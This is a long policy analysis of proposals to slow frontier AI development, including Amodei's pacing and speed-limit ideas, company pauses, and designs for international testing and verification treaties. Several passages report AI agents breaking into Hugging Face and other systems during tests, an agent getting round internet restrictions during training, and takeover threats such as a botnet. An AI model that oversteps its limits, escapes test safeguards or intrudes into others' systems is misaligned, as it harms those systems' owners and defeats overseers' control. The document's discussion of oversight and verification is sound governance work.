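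People could lose some control well before AI research is fully automated. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than staff can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that faster research could also produce dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before evaluators can measure them. These risks are a good reason to prepare for a slowdown but weaker evidence that one is needed now, and the institute's own next step is to draft voluntary industry standards.

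### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

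Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the companies would need an antitrust exemption for the second step. The third might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considered it barely possible.

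AI company employees have also asked governments to pace development, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much such automation would accelerate capabilities or cause severe risks. They recommend that the government set danger thresholds now, and push companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only if a threshold is crossed. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

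In a second essay, published on the day Burnham spoke, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail, along with most of what Anthropic already does voluntarily:

| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally; reports of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
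| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties; regulators could block training, internal use or release | Outside tests by agreement; no outside power to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | METR and others, on differing terms |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model could not help build later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work; an agency could extend the wait | A trial wait of 14 days, with the same exception |
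| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching progress in safety | Training of the next model postponed by at least six weeks |

The power to block a model during training or internal use would be the largest change. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a regulator who could act only at release would have been too late. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he doesn't say where to set them, so nobody can yet tell which models the fifth principle would stop.

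Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and reports fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He has a stake in the law he proposes because his company is preparing to go public and would have to compete under it.

### How much would a 90-day wait slow development?

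Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. During the wait, people would study the new model before it helped build the next one. The company's staff and its older models could keep working.

Suppose a company takes 75 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. If no useful work could start without that help, a 90-day wait for it would lengthen the cycle to 165 days and cut the pace by more than half. In practice, much of the work would go ahead during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

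The wait matters more if AI shortens the 75 days. However fast development became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four handovers a year from one model to its successor, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. The legal wait would therefore do little to reverse the recent acceleration, but it would limit the number of handovers a year. It would not limit how much more capable each new model was.

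A developer might avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none of which produced a "much more capable" model. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

Even a 90-day wait is short compared with the time it takes to make laws. On the faster trend, METR's time horizon doubles every four months and would grow 64-fold during the AI Act's 24-month wait for enforcement. Limiting that growth to fourfold would require a doubling time of 12 months, or a third of the present rate of progress. Amodei's plan doesn't guarantee such a slowdown, and governments would still need faster ways to make and update rules.

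### What happened when companies paused?

OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their work twice in 2026:

| Company and date announced | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment; its largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
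| Anthropic, August | Followed its disclosure that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests | External cyber evaluations; the riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got round internet restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
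| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Initial training of its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training; no fixed date for releases |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. Accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the chatbot incident triggered it, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

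In every case the company itself decided, or will decide, when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In September it made resuming conditional on confidence in its safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the suspended work by then.

The first three pauses show that a leading developer can stop major work at short notice. They are weaker evidence of restraint, because both companies had just had embarrassing failures and needed time to fix them. Anthropic's November delay is a better test. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would halve its lead.

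In the two-developer game, Anthropic chose to be the careful developer with no assurance that its rival would do the same. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and had no duty to slow down in return. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, had both praised the September essay, but neither offered to delay a model in the replies quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

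In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because rivals would carry on. Nine months later it delayed a model even though they were carrying on. So a company can restrain itself voluntarily even when it loses something by doing so. But whether it does depends on what its leaders think at the time, and Anthropic's public promise turned out to be a poor guide to what its leaders would do.

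### Would rivals or China catch up?

A law that made all American developers wait could prevent a careful one from being overtaken by its American rivals, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Repeated delays could use up the rest, though the actual loss would be smaller because developers would keep working during each delay.

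Amodei's answer is to slow Chinese developers as well, by tightening controls on chip exports and limiting their remote access to data centres. The blogger thezvi agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both may be too confident about the controls, because Nvidia once got around them for about a year with modified chips.

A delay used to improve security could leave the United States further ahead of China if China is stealing American model weights. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already taking them from American companies. If so, every advance those companies make helps China too. Anthropic said one purpose of its six-week delay was to better protect its next model's weights. The security argument supports only a pause long enough to secure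 the weights, and it doesn't help if Chinese developers can catch up through their own research.

### Who would gain, and who should decide?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that only companies with "armies of lawyers" could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would write them and shut out everyone else. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but the exemption wouldn't help a challenger about to reach the frontier.

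The effect on competition depends on which principle Congress adopts. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because its models are the most likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, while a company catching up might not have to wait. A ban on training beyond a capability threshold could instead favor the leaders. If Anthropic and OpenAI had already passed the threshold when the law took effect, they could keep selling their models while a challenger had to prove that its own was safe enough to train. Applying the same safety test to existing models would remove much of that advantage.

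Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A regulator with power over training could favour particular companies or give in to political pressure. Time limits on its orders and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce that danger, though an appeal could delay an urgent order.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei isn't worried enough to postpone the share sale. Karpf argues that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic and relied too much on the industry to police itself. He notes that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators are there because governments require them, under threat of large fines.

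Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism. In it, he calls for binding rules and says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. He also says federal law should let states go further and shouldn't protect companies that comply with it from lawsuits. He argues for voluntary action in the meantime because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

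Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the November proposals but wrote that the company had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams (2026), the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now recommends nearly the opposite and says he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to take a public position on it.

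### Is slowing down too weak?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The handover calculation partly supports him, since six successive generations a year would still be very fast. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the more basic objection that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so a regulator judging models case by case could end up approving companies that carry on dangerously.

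In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders argued that a driver speeding towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

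A permanent ban would still face the measurement problem, because someone would have to decide which systems surpass human abilities, ideally before a company finished training one. The temporary pause has a practical advantage over Amodei's plan. Development would stay paused until Congress agreed on rules, so the companies would have a strong reason to help pass them. But a deadlock in Congress could make the pause very long.

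Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country, which would show how much his objection depends on China.

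Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI testing agency, takes a position between the two. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to. His estimate is a judgement, but the argument doesn't require odds that high, because a company that has never practised stopping may find it hard to stop in an emergency.

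### What would delay cost?

Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die if they were delayed by a year. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but warns that alarm about recursive self-improvement could lead governments to ban useful work in fields such as biomedicine. It also points out that companies have long used AI to improve AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

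How much a slowdown would hurt patients depends on what it covers. Under Amodei's speed limit, a hospital or laboratory could start using a new model at once, because the wait applies only to building later models. Blocking a release would directly delay the benefits, as does Anthropic's current hold on new frontier models. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably to speed it up. Their approach gives up fewer benefits if the danger turns out to be smaller than UK AISI fears.

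### Could the United States impose a slowdown?

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He can veto a bill based on Amodei's principles, and even after the November elections its supporters would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

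OpenAI has left more room for government limits. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* quotes OpenAI's September statement that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and reports its view that the decision to pursue it should depend partly on informed democratic choices. This condition would not rule out the partial automation that worries UK AISI.

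American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. Wiblin cites polls in which 67% say that AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin thinks Congress might find it easier to agree on protecting model weights from China, and that a law could make companies secure their weights before they train more powerful models. Such a law would slow some developers, but many opponents of slowing AI development already accept the reason for it.

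## Could states agree on binding international testing?

States have let international inspectors into chemical plants and nuclear sites, so binding international tests of AI models are possible in principle. But the governments that most want such an agreement have few frontier developers, and the United States, which has most of them, rejects global control of AI. Many treaties have also changed very little after coming into force.

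### Do treaties change what states do?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) pooled existing research on treaties of every kind. Hoffman describes the work in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. It then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies.

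Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. A country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to its partners' markets, which may explain part of the difference. In the other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties work better. Poirier and Hoffman also recommend them to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Where treaties had an effect, it seemed to come more from governments adjusting to what other governments expected than from slow legal processes.

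These averages cover the treaties that researchers chose to study, and states choose which treaties to join, as chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. The averages are a reason for caution about an AI treaty, but no one can use them to predict how a particular one would turn out.

Even a treaty that everyone obeys may achieve little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom asked why states seemed to keep most of their agreements without much enforcement. They answered that most agreements required little more than states would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it moved states far from that baseline, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

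In the two-developer game, a developer that skipped tests alone gained one point, so an expected penalty slightly above one point was enough to deter it. If a treaty required six months of testing instead of six weeks, and the gain from skipping rose to four points, the expected penalty would have to exceed four. A treaty that let every developer choose its own tests might have perfect compliance without enforcement, but the developers would carry on as before.

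Governments may promise less when a commitment is binding. In a 1998 book on environmental agreements, David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff found that governments sometimes aimed higher in non-binding texts, because they made binding promises only when they were sure they could keep them. In 1988, for instance, European and North American governments signed a binding protocol to freeze their emissions of nitrogen oxides. Twelve of them also signed a non-binding declaration to cut these emissions by about 30%. Several of the twelve missed that target, but a country that cut its emissions by only 15% would still have done more than the protocol required.

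California's frontier AI law also left out the companies' Seoul promise to stop. To improve on the voluntary texts, a treaty must keep their difficult parts and add enforcement, and some governments will then refuse to sign.

### Germs, chemicals and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the military's role until 1992.

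Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. AI developers and governments could make the same two objections to outside testing, and either could be true.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 set up a permanent body of inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. States must declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors check the declarations. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

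However, states can make false declarations. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but kept part of its programme, and investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty for a war crime. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no state used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspections therefore worked well for declared weapons and facilities but much less well for hidden ones.

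The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast and effective treaty. Chemists warned about these chemicals in 1974, and in May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. According to *Lessons for COP30*, the protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

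Several parts of the Montreal Protocol's design could carry over to AI. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. A fund paid for developing countries to switch to substitutes. Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, by a qualified majority if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds all members after about six months without new ratification. They used this procedure in 1990 and 1992 to turn a 50% cut into a near-complete phase-out. An AI treaty could let its members update computing thresholds in the same way.

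The politics were easier, though. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and by 1986 the main American industry group supported international limits, partly because it expected domestic limits that would not apply to foreign rivals. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of a banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Air sampling could not detect an untested AI model.

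### The one binding treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* lists human dignity, transparency and oversight, and accountability among the convention's principles.

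Parties must also have a system to assess and reduce AI's risks, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party decides whether to require testing before first use. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state may decide how to deal with other companies, which usually include the developers of frontier models.

Exemptions remove much of the convention's remaining force. It doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover agents that escape from a test and break into somebody's network, though the drafters were probably thinking of other cases.

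The convention does not become binding until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after the signing ceremony, none had ratified it.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | How others can check | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1975 | No inspections; complaints to the UN Security Council | Whatever the Council agrees, subject to veto |
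| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | Yearly reports; air sampling | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 | Regular inspections, and inspections on demand | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN |
| Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | After five ratifications | States' own reports | No fixed penalty |

### The September call for control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a more ambitious text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), during the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026. It opens with the benefits of AI, then points to systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

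According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the leaders want developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment, as well as independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. The call does not create this institution or define the thresholds.

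Press counts of the signatories differ. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. These numbers match if the 22 include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. Reports of 21 or 22 countries probably count Finland twice or treat the Commission as a country. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates joined, but the United States, China and Britain did not. France, Italy and Poland were also missing, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Seven weeks later, France launched its own Paris Call.

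The organisers made the text easy to accept by not asking for a pause or slowdown and by leaving the form of the institution open. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doesn't want people to reject the idea just because of the UN connection. Støre suggested the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency as more focused places to continue.

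### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when the G20, a forum of the largest economies, meets in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that he proposed on the day he told MPs of UK AISI's warning:

- People should keep control of AI systems, with the ability to notice problems and step in.
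- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for instance in science and medicine.

The third item sounds more like an audit of a company's procedures than a test of its models, and none of the four clearly requires a test before release. UK AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these may give more detail. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, has separately called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

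ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Burnham wants leaders to ratify the agreement in Manchester. They could endorse a text there, but the G20 cannot make law, and each country would still have to ratify a treaty under its own constitution. In the United States, ratification normally requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, but rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. A president can also make an international agreement without the Senate, but the next president could leave it just as easily.

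In September Burnham sought a single set of global principles and standards, as Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported, but by December the government was talking about a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The G20 decides by consensus, so a global standard agreed there would need the support of the United States and China, and either could insist on weaker wording. A coalition could write stricter rules but would have to do so outside the G20.

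### Did companies sign the Dumfries House Principles?

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, published ten Dumfries House Principles on AI on 4 December 2026. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland in September. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks with the participants.

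The companies helped to write the principles, and some executives publicly welcomed them, but no company signed. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* says that leading firms "agreed" the principles, but Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon only as contributors and lists no signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none of the companies has formally signed, but that royal sources regard their help with the drafting and their attendance at the launch as signs of voluntary support.

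The principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, which makes them weaker than the Seoul commitments. However, one passage states that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). Governments that want a treaty setting such limits can quote this passage to companies that helped draft it. Stuart Russell welcomed the principles and said that governments should now listen to what AI developers themselves say about the dangers.

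### What would Washington and Beijing accept?

The Trump administration has opposed a global regulator from the start. At the UN in September 2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration has been more open to agreements that it controls, such as the White House accord, voluntary testing by CAISI and cooperation with allies. The United States also belongs to a ten-member network of government testing bodies, along with Britain, the EU, Japan and others. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network exchanges methods but has no power over developers.

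China officially supports much of what the September call proposes. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported risk-based testing and discussion of an international AI institution within the UN. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. China also insists that every country has an equal right to develop AI and objects to exclusive groups that hold others back, an objection aimed largely at American controls on chip exports. When Western governments and companies agreed on testing at Bletchley in 2023, China was not present and didn't join, according to Hindustan Times' *UK AI Summit*.

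These positions make a global inspectorate unlikely. China might ask for access to advanced chips in return for accepting inspections, which American politicians of both parties would find hard to grant. Each country would also expect the other to use inspectors as spies. Conditions for arms control in general are also poor. The Finnish institute FIIA notes that the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and that Russia suspended its participation in the main treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 2023.

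The two governments have started to talk, however. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for warning each other about an escaped agent falls far short of testing, but it doesn't require either side to reveal a model, and both would benefit from avoiding a misunderstanding during an attack.

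The Cold War offers a modest precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests that August. The hotline didn't produce the treaty, which diplomats had been discussing since 1958. The two sides couldn't agree on inspections, so they reached a deal only by leaving out underground tests. Each could already detect most explosions above ground from outside the other's territory. An early agreement between the United States and China may likewise have to cover only what each can check without entering the other's laboratories.

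### What would a testing treaty have to say?

"Mandatory testing", the phrase in the September call, leaves open nearly everything that governments would argue about. Several researchers have published more detailed designs.

#### Which models?

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed treaty proposals in 2025 and recommended strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A much stricter draft that year, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any such limit will become outdated, so the treaty would need a procedure for adjusting it, like the Montreal Protocol's. The treaty should also cover models that a company uses only internally, given the Hugging Face break-in.

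#### Who runs the tests?

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies, much as the UN's aviation agency checks how well governments supervise their airlines. Each government would test or license its own developers. If its supervision fell short, other members would refuse to import products built with its AI or to sell it advanced chips. This would spare American companies from foreign inspectors, but a government that wants its developers to win would have a reason to supervise them lightly.

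Scholefield and colleagues instead propose that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company practices, and have the power to pause development. Their approach is stricter, and the United States would be harder to persuade. A compromise would be for the institute in the developer's home country to lead each test while a second country's institute takes part, as the British and American institutes did with two models in 2024.

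#### What result triggers what?

Before a figure like the 29.2% from UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra could delay a release, states would have to agree on the maximum allowed rate, whether safeguards should be on during the test, and who can order a delay and for how long.

They would also have to specify the number of runs. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model misbehaves at exactly that rate. In 20 runs, there is about a 26% chance that it would misbehave at least twice, for a measured rate of at least 10%. A developer could fairly complain about a ban based on so few runs. With several hundred runs, the measured rate would usually be within a few percentage points of the true one, but the test would take longer and cost more.

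Fixed tests go out of date quickly, as Zero Energy did, so the treaty should probably contain the procedure and leave the tests and limits to a technical annex. Members could update the annex by majority vote.

#### How are secrets protected?

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states protect confidential information during an inspection on demand. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms that they choose, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it conceals has nothing to do with weapons. In AI testing, the model could stay on the developer's computers while testers send it tasks and record the answers, so that no tester holds a copy of the weights.

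Some test results would be dangerous to share, such as a working method for making a pathogen. Only a few testers should see these, and other countries could receive just the conclusion. But a government that sees only the conclusion has to trust the testers, so it would probably want at least one of its own people present during the tests.

#### How would anyone catch a cheat?

A developer could cheat by training a model in secret, or by submitting a safer model for testing than the one it uses. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect both in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips in large data centres would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were training, meaning a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the stored fingerprints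 match runs the developer has declared. They could also compare the fingerprint of a model in use with the fingerprint of the one they tested.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run uses a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors check *n*, the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a run on 1% of the chips, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of detection. For a run on 0.1%, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has tampered with the stored fingerprints. Smuggled chips in a hidden data centre would never be in the sample, the same weakness that Syria exploited in the chemical weapons treaty.

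Verification therefore doesn't have to depend on a single method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. They include security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. Some need more research before rivals could rely on them. Staff and whistleblowers are available now, and they could also report things that chips don't record, such as a manager's decision to hide a bad result.

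### Should willing states start without the United States and China?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, and only such an agreement could slow both sides together. But nobody knows when the two countries might reach one. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, and they have almost certainly missed that deadline. Until the United States and China agree, other countries would have no say over models that can affect them, as Australia found when OpenAI's agent entered a government portal.

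Willing states could begin sooner, though disarmament treaties made this way have had mixed results. In 1997 a group of mostly small and medium-sized countries agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Over 160 countries joined, and legal trade in the mines nearly stopped. But in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, in force since 2021, has no nuclear-armed members and hasn't led to the removal of any warheads.

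A coalition on AI would have leverage that the opponents of landmines lacked, because its members are the developers' customers. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and earns a fifth of it in coalition countries. If those countries admit only tested models, refusing a test puts $10 billion a year at risk, far more than the test would cost. The developer might still refuse if it expected a lead of a few months to be worth more, or it might sell the coalition an older model. The threat of exclusion would be much more credible if the EU joined, because the Commission can already order a model off the EU market.

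This leverage applies only to sales. A coalition couldn't inspect a training run in California or Shanghai, or stop a company from using an untested model for its own research. Its members would also be reluctant to limit their own developers while American and Chinese developers continued without limits, although few members have developers at the frontier.

The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it. No country had to act until most of its competitors were bound too. If the same two-thirds threshold applied to frontier computing, the United States could block the whole agreement by refusing to ratify it.

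States could avoid this by giving different duties different starting dates. Incident reporting, shared test methods and tests before sale would be useful even if only 20 countries adopted them, so willing states could start on those immediately. Training limits and data centre inspections could wait until the United States and China had both ratified. If either government later changed its mind, perhaps after a serious accident, it could join a working system without first having to negotiate what counts as a test.
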